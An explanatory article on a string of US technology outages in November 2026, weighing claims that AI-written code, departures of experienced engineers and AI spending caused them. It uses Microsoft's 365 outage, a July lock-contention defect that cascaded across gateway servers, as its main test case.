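# The claim that AI-written code and the loss of experienced engineers caused the November 2026 outages

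## The outages of November 2026 and the explanations offered for them

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, computer failures at ten large organisations interrupted email, air travel, payroll, banking and a classified government network in the United States. An outage is a period when a service stops working or works too badly to use. Outages are common, but these came close together and hit services whose loss people notice immediately. Within days, the public was arguing about a common cause.

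One explanation was that companies had let experienced software engineers go and relied instead on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text and code that can write both on request. The engineer Tim Allen made this claim most directly, in a guest post for the news site Technical.ly on 20 November. Here, "AI-written code" means code that an LLM produced, whether or not a person reviewed it before release.

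### The week in order

Microsoft's failure came first and was the largest. It affected Microsoft 365, a subscription bundle of workplace programs that includes Outlook email and the meeting program Teams. Microsoft issued a preliminary post-incident report, an operator's own account of what failed, why, and what it will change. According to that report, as relayed in EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026), the outage lasted from 11:20 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday 12 November to 11:10 the next morning. Most affected users could not reach their mailboxes. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, put the number of affected users at 450 million, a round figure that looks more like the whole customer base than a count of people who lost email.

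On Friday 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped every departure in the country. According to the FAA's question-and-answer page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, a technical problem began at about 3:30 p.m. and affected 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. The stop lasted more than four hours according to ABC News, and about five according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). The FAA counted roughly 12,462 cancelled flights that day but said the ground stop did not cause all of them. By Sunday the total had passed 18,000, and The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) described travellers sleeping in airports and hiring removal trucks to get home.

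Workday, whose software employers use for payroll and timekeeping, failed on the same Friday. It put all the customer systems in one of its production environments, WD1, into maintenance while it investigated. Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who writes about software failures, found no public report from the company when he compiled *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), so the length of this outage is less certain than Microsoft's. He also listed a Friday failure that most news lists left out, at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

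The event on Sunday 15 November was smaller. It affected US-EAST-1, a group of data centres in northern Virginia run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. From 12:38 UTC, customers using US-EAST-1 had trouble connecting, signing in and opening accounts. outages.live's *Increased Connectivity issues in US-EAST-1 (N. Virginia)* (2026) rated the service "degraded", and AWS's first notices gave no end time.

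On Monday 16 November, United Airlines lost several applications its pilots use, including crew messaging. Deutscher reported a 30-minute interruption that affected fewer than 150 flights, but an Associated Press headline in Hochstein's list gave the length as an hour and a half. The same day, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, took longer than usual to serve some customers. It also delayed transactions with other banks, which affected people who did not bank with Chase. Chase said processing returned to normal later that day.

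Three more organisations had trouble on Tuesday 17 November. One was the NSA, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, which acknowledged a "temporary degradation" of internal systems. The affected system was NSANet, the network on which its staff exchange classified information. Tucker and Toropin (2026), in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, reported that it was offline, but a source told Matishak (2026), in *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*, that it was working intermittently. Another of Matishak's sources said it had been unstable for weeks. If so, the trouble began before 17 November and only became public that day. The agency staggered its employees' arrivals so that tens of thousands of them would not log in at once, and by evening it had closed the campus to most of them. Matishak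 (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reported that the disruption ran into a second day. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*, reported that by Friday people familiar with the network were calling it fixed.

Apple's customers lost access to Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store on Tuesday morning, and the company's status page marked everything resolved by 6 p.m. Eastern time. Marriott guests could not sign in to the hotel chain's website or app for part of the day, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026).

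### The public alarm and the cyberattack rumour

Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about apps and sites that have stopped working, provides the closest thing to a public measure of the week's outages. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that it logged 6.4 million US reports in the seven days ending on 17 November, four times as many as in a typical week, and 14 million worldwide, three times the usual level. Microsoft accounted for nearly 3.9 million of the US reports, or about three-fifths. Chase drew some 90,000, roughly 165 times its normal level. On Tuesday 17 November, Downdetector flagged 67 US services, compared with 16 on a typical day.

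These counts of complaints show how many people noticed a failure and reported it, but not what caused it. They also would not include an outage on a classified network like the NSA's.

*Tech Paranoia Intensifies After Outages Roil Public Trust* (Stone, Gallagher and Robertson, 2026) reported that alarmed shoppers bought up non-perishable food, water and batteries at the warehouse chain Costco, and that most of its expensive generators had sold out online by Sunday. A friend of the chief information security officer at Salesforce, a business software company, asked him whether she should change all her passwords, and he told her to "calm down and carry on" (McMillan, 2026, *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*). A rumour also spread that the internet and the banks would shut down worldwide on 17 November. It apparently grew out of a routine test of the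 national emergency alert system scheduled for that afternoon. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) traced how anonymous cryptocurrency accounts and short videos enlarged the rumour.

The most popular theory online was that all the failures were connected, and many people assumed that hackers were responsible. A forged statement in the name of Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, fed speculation about North Korean and Russian hackers. Bots also helped spread the theories. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports an estimate by PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media, that suspected bots wrote about 30% of the conspiratorial posts. But bots are common in online discussion of any subject, and for Workday's outage PeakMetrics attributed 34% of the conspiratorial posts and 27% of the other posts to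 them. The operators' silence probably did more to encourage speculation. Speculative posts about Microsoft nearly tripled on the second day, once the failure had lasted more than twelve hours without a clear explanation.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, said on 17 November that the government had "zero evidence" of hackers, criminals or another state behind any of the incidents, and that their causes were distinct. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said officials had looked closely and ruled out cyberattacks. Chris Krebs, who ran the federal cybersecurity agency during the first Trump administration, agreed that the available evidence suggested the outages were not connected.

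Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that his officials considered the outages unrelated, but then quoted an unnamed adviser who thought that "SI", the administration's term for AI, was responsible. Senator Josh Hawley said that it would be the greatest coincidence in history if the outages were unconnected, and House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries asked for briefings.

A denial issued within days of an event is weak evidence by itself, but other evidence supported this one. Several operators had by then described specific technical faults, and United, Chase and Marriott each said separately that they had found no sign of an attack. Hochstein reviewed the reporting on nine incidents one by one and found none that involved an attack. Past outages also support the denial. Whittaker (2026), who had covered such events for more than a decade, wrote in *Outages keep piling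 up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that the answer to "is it cyber?" is almost always no.

Real attacks did take place that month, which may have helped the rumour spread. On 16 November an intruder exploited a flaw at Optimizely, which supplies website-testing tools, and planted malicious code in some customers' projects. Optimizely said fewer than 5% of its customers were affected. Hackers also breached an unclassified system at the CIA. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* (2026) covered both the attacks and the ordinary failures and reported no common campaign. More than a week after the last outage, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani still had no official finding of a link to report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

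### The explanations that remained

People offered four explanations other than an attack. Clayton blamed a rush to install patches (software changes made to fix flaws), and Senator Mark Warner added that AI tools were now finding security flaws faster than organisations could safely repair them. Allen and others blamed AI-written code and the loss of the engineers who understood the systems, a suspicion that also appeared in posts linking Microsoft's outage to its recent layoffs. Whittaker pointed to old systems and decades of underinvestment. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, told Gioino that the week looked like "a bit of a coincidence".

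Few people held only one of these views. Clayton blamed both patching and the age of the systems, since he thought outdated systems cope badly with new software. Mullin also suggested at one point that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing, according to Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones told Walker that the outages had nothing to do with AI-written code. She saw them as cascading failures, a decades-old phenomenon, and compared them to a broken traffic light at a busy junction, where cars back up, drivers divert into the side streets, and soon the whole district is at a standstill. In that comparison, the volume of traffic and the narrowness of the side streets contribute to the standstill along with the broken light.

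### How engineers take an outage apart

A hypothetical ferry company sells tickets online. Its booking program keeps a list of orders waiting for payment, and the list has room for 999. Nobody has noticed the limit because the list rarely exceeds a few dozen orders. The limit is a latent defect, a bug in running software that has no effect until particular conditions trigger it.

On a holiday Saturday the company patches its payment server, and the restart takes it offline for twenty minutes. Orders arrive at sixty a minute and pile up. After about seventeen minutes the list reaches a thousand orders and the booking program crashes. The restart is the trigger, the event that turns a latent defect or weakness into an outage.

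The company owns a second payment server that could take the orders, but it is away for repair. In June, the company also laid off the only engineer who knew how to empty the list by hand. Her former colleagues try a rollback, which means returning a system to the version that ran before a change. This doesn't help because the defect is in the booking program, which the patch didn't change. They need five hours for a repair that she could have made in one. The missing server and engineer are contributing conditions, meaning that they made the outage more likely, larger or longer but did not trigger it.

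Changing any one of several facts would have changed the outcome. If the list had had room for 5,000 orders, customers would have waited twenty minutes and complained. If the company had installed the patch at four on a Tuesday morning, with five orders a minute coming in, the list would have stopped growing at a hundred. A working second server would have kept it nearly empty. If the engineer had still been on staff, the crash would still have happened, but ticket sales would have resumed four hours sooner. A newspaper that blamed the security patch for the ferry company's outage and a trade union that blamed the layoff for its length would both be right.

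The explanations for the November outages can be sorted the same way. Hurried patching is a source of triggers. AI-written code would mostly introduce latent defects, although an LLM could also have written the change that triggered an outage. An engineer's absence is a contributing condition, because it can let a bad change through or prolong a repair but doesn't crash a system by itself. Old equipment, like a latent defect, is a weakness that causes an outage only when something triggers it. Coincidence explains only the timing of the outages, so any of the other explanations could still hold at a given company.

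The claim about AI-written code is hard to check from outside, because a limit of 999 that a programmer typed in 2009 would cause the same crash on the same Saturday, and the same five-hour outage, as one that an LLM wrote last March. Only the company's own records could show who or what wrote the line and who approved it.

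## What the claim says, and its different versions

Tim Allen is principal engineer at Wharton Research Data Services, part of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and helps run Philadelphia's user group for the programming language Python. He does not work for any of the organisations whose systems failed. In *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, Allen (2026) went through the failures at Microsoft, the FAA, Chase, Apple and the NSA, and added those at the bank Wells Fargo and the passenger railway Amtrak.

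Allen calls the outages "absolutely related", but only "indirectly", through the hype around AI. He does not think one fault or one attacker caused them all, and he rejects the idea of a cyberattack beyond what the country routinely faces from Russia, China and North Korea. In his account, the hype led to the failures in three ways. Executives have taken in so much of it that they make bad decisions. Government officials believe it too, and have weakened the country's security as a result. Software engineers get too little practice to stay sharp. Allen counts himself among these engineers. In code review, where an engineer reads another's proposed change before release, he admits to "rubber stamping code I should have reviewed more thoroughly".

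Weaker security mostly makes break-ins easier, and Allen does not think a break-in caused these outages, so the part of the argument about government officials can explain little about them. The part about executives is broad enough to cover layoffs, orders to use LLMs and cuts to maintenance. His admission about code review is the most concrete part, since it is first-hand and reflects badly on him. But it concerns his own work, and none of the November outages happened where he works.

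Technical.ly's subheading and search description for the post make a stronger claim than Allen's opening. The subheading reads "Execs are slashing staff and relying on LLMs to write code", and gives massive system failures as the result. The search description quotes an expert as saying that "replacing veteran developers with LLM-generated code is breaking systems". Editors usually write such lines, so the words may not be Allen's. They omit his "indirectly" and replace his argument about a climate in which many kinds of mistake become more likely with a claim about faulty code at particular companies.

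A general climate of LLM adoption and staff cuts also doesn't easily explain why the outages happened in the week of 12 November. Companies have been doing both for years, so if these habits cause outages, they should cause more of them throughout the year.

### Four separate claims

Other commentators made related arguments in the same weeks and disagreed about which part of the story was true. Their arguments contain four claims, and any one of them could hold without the rest:

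- AI-written code contained the defect behind the outage.
- Experienced engineers had left, so a defect got through or the repair took longer.
- The engineers who stayed had come to rely on AI, and their skills and their code review had weakened.
- Spending on AI took money and attention away from maintenance.

All four claims could apply to the hypothetical ferry company. Its layoff of the engineer already fits the second. An LLM may also have written the limit of 999, and a colleague who no longer read changes carefully may have approved it. Managers may have put off repairing the spare payment server because they had spent the money on an AI project. An investigator would have to check the code history, the staff list, the approval log and the budget to find out.

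### AI-written code contained the defect

In *Why is Everything Breaking?*, published on 1 December, Alex Hanna and Decca Muldowney spelled out the reasoning of people who blame AI. In this account, a company starts to rely more heavily on LLM-generated code in the systems its customers use, a bug breaks the code, the company can't fix it, and a large outage follows. Hanna and Muldowney allow that this may be true but think the real connection is probably "murkier and less exciting", even though they write the newsletter of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a podcast that mocks inflated claims about AI.

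For the claim to hold at a given company, the fault must lie in software rather than in a cable or a failed machine, an LLM must have written the faulty lines, and the outage must have depended on them. An investigator would start with the version-control history, which records each change with its date, author and approver. But it names the person who submitted the change, who may have pasted in LLM output without saying so. Some coding tools add a note to the history, though an investigator would also want the tool's own record of what it generated.

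Even if a perfect log showed that an LLM wrote the faulty line, a programmer might have made the same mistake. The company's decision to use AI is to blame only if a programmer would probably have done better. Judging that requires comparing how often AI-written and human-written code fail, which can't be done from a single outage.

Several writers who worry about AI doubt that AI-written code failed in November. Chris Woodruff, a software architect who runs workshops on AI coding tools, conceded in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026) that nobody can point to one outage that AI-written code caused, in November or before. He argued that if software that people wrote and reviewed with care can fail like this, code that nobody has read properly will do worse. Ian Betteridge, a technology writer, thought Microsoft was "most likely right" to deny that AI-created code had failed.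 He added in *Ten Blue Links, "have you tried turning Microsoft off and on again?"* (2026) that most of the programmers he had spoken to liked AI coding and found that it helped them catch bugs faster.

Woodruff concedes too much when he states that people had designed, written, reviewed and tested all the failed systems "the old way". He relies on the FAA's and Microsoft's denials of an attack and Microsoft's denial that AI agents were involved, which do not show who or what wrote the software at Workday, Chase or United. The developer Jimmy Breck-McKye was more careful in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level* (2026), noting that companies like Microsoft do not divulge whether they used AI to build the systems that broke.

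### Experienced engineers had left

Most of the argument about departures concerns Microsoft. Less than three weeks before its outage, the company offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 employees, roughly 27% of its workforce. Stevenson (2026) covered both events together in the *Newsweek* article *Microsoft's Self-Inflicted Outage Follows Plan to Cut Quarter of Workforce*, but reported no connection between them other than their timing.

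The headline also misdescribes the buyouts. Microsoft expected only a fraction of the 60,000 to accept, according to a *Seattle Times* report quoted by the blogger Michael Tsai. Tsai (2026), in *Microsoft Workforce Buyouts Amid Record Revenue*, also reported figures for an offer earlier in the year, which about 2,625 of 8,750 eligible employees accepted. At the same 30% rate, about 18,000 people, or 8% of the workforce, would accept the October offer and leave. Few of them can have left by 12 November, less than three weeks after the offer. If departures contributed to Microsoft's outage, they were almost certainly earlier ones.

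Betteridge gave the better argument, because he described how a departure could do harm. He wrote that programmers document what their code does, but the reasons behind it are mostly shared knowledge among the people who work there. Engineers use the term tacit knowledge for what they have learned about a system by working on it and never written down. A company can absorb the loss of one person who has it, but Betteridge feared that Microsoft was losing thousands at once, since buyouts appeal most to senior staff close to retirement.

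An anonymous engineer had made a similar point on Reddit two days after the Microsoft outage began, in r/developersIndia, a forum for Indian programmers. IBTimes UK covered the post in *Senior Engineer Cites Reported 15-Hour Microsoft Outage* (2026), and the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 retold the thread at length in *微软全球大宕机，AI 怎么又成了背锅侠* ("Microsoft's global outage: how did AI become the scapegoat again", 2026). The engineer claimed to have built large projects from scratch for companies in the United States, Europe and South Korea. In his view, LLMs are good at writing code, tests and documentation, but the harder part of the job is understanding how databases, applications and networks depend on one another after years of changes. He wrote that even a rollback requires somebody who knows what to roll back.

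Other users objected that large systems also crashed before generative AI existed, and that one failure at Microsoft proves nothing about layoffs. Some pointed out that an LLM can read logs and locate faults, which might shorten an outage. The original post reasonably explains why experience matters in a crisis, but its author gave no sign of knowing who was on duty at Microsoft that day.

To show that departures mattered, an investigator would need to know who had looked after the part that failed, when they left, and what they knew that their successors didn't. The investigator could find some of this in staff records and the rest in the incident timeline, the minute-by-minute log that engineers keep during an outage. If the log shows that a team spent four hours looking for a setting that a former colleague could have named at once, her absence lengthened the outage. Her presence would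 not have shortened an outage in which the team found the fault in ten minutes and then waited hours for overloaded servers to work through a backlog. Outsiders couldn't tell these two cases apart from the length of the outage alone.

Commentators also drew on an insider account written more than seven months before the outage. In March the engineer Axel Rietschin, who had worked in the core team of Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, began a series of articles about its management with *How Microsoft Vaporized a Trillion Dollars* (Rietschin, 2026). Breck-McKye quoted a passage describing a company that rushed Azure to market, cut corners, and then relied on quick fixes and manual repairs instead of redesigning the system. Betteridge linked to the series as evidence that departures had hollowed Microsoft out, and the blogger Nick Heer linked to it when he called the company's management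 "questionable". The three writers seem to agree about Microsoft's condition, but each relies partly on the same former employee. The rush Rietschin described began with Azure's launch in 2010, long before LLMs could have replaced engineers.

### The engineers who stayed had grown careless

This claim is closest to Allen's own experience. It could be true even if a person wrote the faulty code and nobody had left, because a reviewer who has lost the habit of careful reading will miss a colleague's mistakes as well as an LLM's.

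The Reddit thread contained a second, similar admission, according to 爱范儿. A developer on a project with difficult concurrency problems (many operations running at once and interfering with one another) said an LLM had written a central piece of code that he probably could not have written himself. He tried to understand it but never fully did. He merged it anyway because it passed the existing tests.

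The developer and Allen describe slightly different failings. Allen didn't take the time to understand the code he approved, though he could have, while the developer took the time and still couldn't understand it. A company could correct Allen's habit by giving reviewers more hours or smaller changes to read, which would also fit Woodruff's worry that LLMs produce code faster than anyone can review it. More hours would not have helped the developer, who needed a more experienced colleague. If the company had already let that colleague go, weak review and lost staff would be the same problem.

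The evidence for such a lapse would be in the review history of the change that failed, which shows the size of the change, the time between its submission and its approval, and any questions the reviewer asked. If a reviewer approved a thousand lines in four minutes without comment, that would be strong evidence that nobody read them. An investigator would then have to ask whether careful reading would have caught the defect, since some bugs appear only under heavy traffic and are very hard to spot by reading the code. She would also need the team's older records for comparison, because engineers were approving changes without reading them long before LLMs, and AI is to blame only for whatever has become worse since.

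### AI spending crowded out maintenance

Betteridge's case against Microsoft is mostly about money. The company had committed to $190 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, largely for the data centres that AI needs, and had spent over $30 billion buying back its own shares. Shareholders expected profits to hold up, so the company needed savings, and executives who believed that AI made staff more efficient tried to cut payroll costs. On this account, AI contributed to the outage even if people wrote every line of the failed software.

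The results that Tsai quoted show that Microsoft's operating income rose 21% to $155.2 billion in the fiscal year 2026, so it could have paid for both data centres and upkeep. The argument therefore depends on its executives having chosen to protect profits at the expense of upkeep. Betteridge showed that they wanted to spend less on staff, but not that they spent less on maintaining the servers that failed.

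Hanna and Muldowney reached a similar conclusion by looking at technical debt, the extra work created later when programmers choose speed over quality in code and design. The ferry company's limit of 999 could be a small example, if a programmer in a hurry picked a number that looked big enough and left no note about it. Technical debt builds up in every software company. Reducing it means rewriting code that appears to work, and managers seldom get extra staff for that.

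Hanna and Muldowney argue that pressure to adopt AI makes the old problem worse. Management starts to measure productivity by the amount of code written, and may lay people off. Nobody has time to deal with technical debt, and the people who understood the older systems are gone or overstretched. Such an organisation can break down without releasing any AI-written code, which is why they say the outages are about AI and also not about AI. They cite a case study they developed with members of the New York Times Tech Guild, a union of technology workers, in which management wanted products out quickly even if code review, testing and documentation suffered. The case study covers only one newspaper and comes from one side of a labour dispute.

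Their description of technical debt also limits how much they can blame on AI. They point out that the concept is about 35 years old, and companies neglected the debt throughout that time. To blame AI spending, an investigator would have to show that it made upkeep of the failed system worse. The investigator would need the responsible team's budget and headcount over several years, and a list of the repairs that engineers requested and managers put off, ideally with the reasons. A 2025 note showing that managers postponed a server replacement to pay for an AI project would be good evidence, while a similar postponement in 2016 would point to ordinary neglect. The argument fits the FAA poorly, because a contractor was replacing the agency's old copper lines with optical fibre when the network failed, so the agency was spending money on the kind of work that Hanna and Muldowney say organisations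 avoid.

### Arguments about the whole industry

Some commentators blamed causes older or broader than AI. Breck-McKye called AI "both a cause and a symptom". He counted it as a cause mainly because hackers and researchers can now use it to find complicated flaws within hours, regardless of who wrote the code. He thought the deeper problem began about ten years ago, when companies started renting computers from cloud providers and building programs out of free components that strangers had written. They needed fewer specialists, and the people closest to the work lost the influence to raise an alarm. If he is right, engineers were losing their understanding of their own systems well before LLMs could write usable programs.

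Jason Koebler, of the technology news site 404 Media, told people who asked him about the outages that things were breaking for many different reasons, often with no explicit connection to AI. *BREAKING: Everything* (Koebler, 2026) described the failures as symptoms of the same trends in government and the technology industry, though not directly connected. This is close to Allen's "indirectly", but puts much less of the blame on AI. Koebler also warned that people tend to link any string of outages, and then include incidents that would normally go unnoticed, such as a cyberattack on the International Ice Hockey Federation.

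The writer Cory Doctorow made a different argument, about monopoly. *I told you so* (Doctorow, 2026) was published while many people were still waiting for their email, and in it he called Microsoft "too big to live". He argued that opponents of antitrust law had made it nearly impossible to enforce, because regulators must now establish which market a company has monopolised and then prove that it intended to hold a monopoly. Weak enforcement could explain why so many organisations depended on the same supplier, and so why one failure reached so many of them. It doesn't explain why the supplier failed, and Doctorow's argument would be just as strong whatever the cause.

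The claim covers ten organisations, but almost all the specific evidence these writers give about staffing and spending concerns Microsoft. Betteridge, Stevenson and Tsai wrote about its buyouts, and Rietschin wrote about its engineering. None of them offered comparable facts about Workday, Apple or United, so the claim rests mainly on what people know or suspect about Microsoft.

### Whether companies would hide the cause

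Hanna and Muldowney think the public will probably never learn whether AI-written code was to blame. Private companies have reason not to admit it, since they want to defend their investments in AI and do not want to rehire the people they laid off. Heer (2026) had raised a similar worry on 13 November in *The Microsoft Outage Is a Warning for the World*. He thought it too early to speculate about layoffs and AI-based development, though he found it plausible that they had played some part. But because Microsoft sells AI tools to programmers, he would find it hard to trust a Microsoft report that ruled AI out entirely.

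Companies do have a motive to deny that AI-written code caused an outage. This is a good reason to give their denials less weight, but not to believe the opposite. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that AI-written code caused a certain company's outage, and that the company would keep quiet 95% of the time if this were true. Companies rarely publish who wrote their code, so a company whose outage had another cause might also say nothing 90% of the time. The company's silence should then raise the reader's suspicion from 10% to about 10.5%. The numbers are invented, but silence will change the reader's suspicion little whenever companies are about equally likely to stay silent in both cases.

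A denial works the same way. If 90% of guilty companies and 95% of innocent ones would issue one, hearing it should lower the suspicion from 10% to about 9.5%. A reader who distrusts the company completely can ignore the denial and stay at 10%. If she treats both silence and denial as signs of guilt, nothing the company does can count in its favour, and she has stopped testing the claim. Hanna and Muldowney avoid this mistake. They use the motive to explain why evidence may never appear, and then argue for a different cause.

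They may also be too pessimistic about secrecy. Slashdot's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage* (2026) relays a Reuters report, published eleven days after Microsoft's outage ended, on internal memos about a "Code Red" overhaul of the company's engineering and crisis response. Former employees also publish, as Rietschin did, and engineers who have lost their jobs to AI have good reason to talk if AI then broke something. Operators also differ in their motive to conceal. A bank that buys its coding tools loses less by admitting that they failed, and might even prefer to blame the vendor. The lack of a leak after three weeks doesn't mean much, but if several years pass without one, the claim that AI-written code contained the defect will look weaker.

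The FAA's administrator said he had seen no evidence that AI was involved, according to 爱范儿. Hanna and Muldowney want Congress to force an extensive investigation of the agency's failure. Congress can demand the FAA's contracts, change logs and staffing records, which a private company could withhold from the public.

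## What is known about the Microsoft 365 outage

Microsoft has disclosed more about its outage than most of the other operators, so the claim is easiest to test there. The company gave customers a preliminary post-incident report on 15 November. The next day Charles Lamanna, the executive vice president in charge of its Copilot AI assistant, posted an abridged version on X. A final 15-page report followed on 20 November. Microsoft released the full reports only to customers, but Hochstein found a link to the preliminary one on Reddit, and the consultancy 365Fanatic put the final one on its website with a plain-language summary, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

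The outage affected customers in 74 countries. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports of disruption at hospitals, police departments, schools and Japanese government offices. Some doctors could not send patients updates about their medication. Bob Venero, who runs a company that sells Microsoft's products, said businesses had lost "millions and millions of dollars" in a day (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*).

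### How one defect disabled most of the servers

The fault was in the gateway servers of Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. These servers accept connections from users' devices and pass them on to the machines behind. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes the sequence of events given in the preliminary report. In July, Microsoft installed an update it had built specifically for these servers. The update passed load testing, in which engineers send a system heavy artificial traffic, and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But it contained a defect that caused lock contention inside an internal Windows process.

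A server's processor has many cores, which can work on different requests at the same time. Sometimes several cores need to change the same data, such as a shared list of open connections. Writing to it all at once could corrupt it, so programmers protect it with a lock that only one core can hold at a time, while the others wait. Lock contention occurs when so many cores need the same lock that they spend much of their time waiting for it.

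Adding cores makes this worse. In a hypothetical example, each request takes a core one millisecond, and the core needs the lock for a twentieth of that time, so the lock can serve at most 20,000 requests a second, however many cores the server has. Eight cores can process only 8,000 requests a second, so they use the lock 40% of the time and seldom wait long for it. Forty cores could process 40,000, but the lock limits them to 20,000. The 40-core server runs well at 15,000 requests a second, but at 21,000 it falls behind by 1,000 requests every second. The waiting requests fill its memory, and in many programs the waiting cores keep checking whether the lock is free, which wastes processor time.

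Microsoft's load tests concentrated on weaker hardware with fewer cores. In the example, an eight-core server would pass any load test because its cores would reach their limit long before the lock did. The larger servers would run well until traffic exceeded the lock's limit, so a defect like this can go unnoticed for months.

In the final report, Microsoft (2026) listed three conditions that together triggered the defect on 12 November: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had failed over (switched to a backup route) to the Exchange Online gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft had put the reduction in capacity at nearly 14% in the preliminary report. If the servers were all of similar size, that reduction alone gave each server still running about 16% more work than usual, before any Teams traffic arrived.

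Microsoft said these conditions were within normal limits and would not have disrupted the service without the defect. Similarly, the hypothetical ferry company's limit of 999 orders was harmless until a restart on a busy Saturday.

When a gateway server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to the next working one. That server had the same defect and now had more work, so it failed too. In under two hours, over four-fifths of the servers had stopped responding. If demand had stayed constant, each remaining server would have received more than five times its usual traffic. Spare machines protect a service against faults that affect one machine at a time, such as a broken disk, but here every spare had the same bug. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, also listed among the causes a failed containment system, which is meant to stop a fault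 in one part of a system from reaching the others.

### Why the repair took almost a day

The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft then monitored the service and cleared the email backlog for another 12 hours before declaring the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on Saturday 14 November, according to 365Fanatic.

Restarting the servers did not work at first because backlogged traffic overwhelmed them again as soon as they came back. Microsoft said it had not designed its automated recovery for such a broad failure. In a status message during the outage, it said its actions so far had "not provided the anticipated relief". By then, engineers were isolating some of the servers, restarting components and letting traffic back in to see whether the machines would stay up.

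Lamanna wrote that because the bug was several months old, Microsoft's "normal rollback, flighting, and feature flags" could not quickly reverse it. Flighting means releasing a change to a small group of users first, and a feature flag is a switch that turns off a piece of code without a new release. All three methods work best on a recent change that engineers already suspect. Returning the servers to their state before July would presumably have removed everything Microsoft had changed since, including security fixes. Instead, the engineers wrote a new update that returned only the faulty part of Windows to its earlier behaviour. Microsoft then restored service gradually, checking at each stage that the servers were stable.

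### What Microsoft denied

Microsoft gave several explanations in just over a week:

| Date | Cause that Microsoft gave | Source |
|---|---|---|
| During the outage | A core process on the affected servers was becoming overwhelmed, which reduced capacity | Tsai |
| During the outage | Servers were failing automated health checks, and increased traffic was not the cause | Tsai |
| 13 November | A problem from an earlier network capacity upgrade had surfaced after a recent network change | Tsai |
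| 15 November | A defect from July, combined with Teams traffic and an unrelated loss of nearly 14% of capacity | Constantin |
| 20 November | The same defect, combined with planned maintenance, Teams traffic and peak North American traffic | Microsoft |

These accounts may be consistent. The "capacity upgrade" of 13 November may be the "planned maintenance" in the final report, and an ordinary volume of traffic can overload a defective server. The accounts may also have changed because engineers learned more as they investigated. But Microsoft's early statements were provisional, including its denial that AI was involved.

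Microsoft made that denial on Friday 13 November, while it was still restoring service, saying, "This was a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents." Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says day-long outage triggered by technical issue* (2026) covered it the same day. The slash makes it unclear whether Microsoft meant AI of any kind or only AI agents, which are LLM systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The news agency Reuters later paraphrased it as "AI agents".

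The denial most naturally means that no AI agent had carried out the network upgrade or the later network change, because in the next sentence of the statement Microsoft was still blaming the upgrade and did not mention July. On the broadest reading, the denial also covers the authorship of the July code. It is therefore reasonable evidence about the trigger but weak evidence about who or what wrote the defective code.

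Some engineers may have known about the July code by the 13th, since they had to find it before writing the fix. But a team can repair faulty code without checking who wrote it or which tools they used. Reuters reported the denial again on 24 November, after the final report, but did not say whether Microsoft had renewed it or extended it to the July update.

### Who or what wrote the July code

Nobody appears to have disclosed who or what wrote the defective code. In the executive summary of the final report, Microsoft described where the defect was and what triggered it. Lamanna explained why the usual tools could not reverse it. Neither identified an author. If Microsoft had admitted anywhere in the 15 pages that an LLM wrote the code, one of its customers would almost certainly have publicised it by now. The lack of such an admission is only weak evidence that an LLM didn't write it,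 since post-incident reports usually describe a defect and not the person or tool that produced it.

The claim that AI-written code contained the defect therefore meets part of the test at Microsoft, because the fault was in software and the outage depended on it. However, it is not known whether AI wrote the faulty code. An LLM may well have written some of the July change, since such tools were common among programmers by mid-2026, but that is a guess based on the industry, not evidence about this update.

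It is also unclear whether a human programmer would have avoided the mistake. Locks that work on small machines and fail on large ones are an old problem, and the load tests would have missed the defect whoever wrote it. The defect was specific to a configuration of Windows that Exchange Online used and was not in the standard version. Other companies run standard Windows on large servers and may report a problem before it becomes serious, but Microsoft had to rely much more on its own tests for a version built for its own gateways.

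### The staff cuts

People began to link the outage to Microsoft's staff cuts before it was over. Leong (2026), in *Microsoft's Historic 365 Outage Nears 24 Hours After Deep Workforce Cuts*, reported the speculation on 13 November. The same day, Al Jazeera quoted the commentator Goodwins, who blamed a "draining of corporate memory" and said that "all the experienced people, the people who built the stuff up, have left". That can't be literally true of a company with more than 200,000 employees, and he did not name a team or a person in the passage that Tsai reproduced. Al Jazeera linked his remark to its 23 April article about layoffs at Meta and buyouts at Microsoft.

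About 2,625 employees, or roughly 1.2% of Microsoft's workforce, accepted an offer, probably the April one. The larger October offer came too late to matter much. Landymore (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* that Microsoft had also laid off or forced out thousands of workers over the past year, but gave no exact figure.

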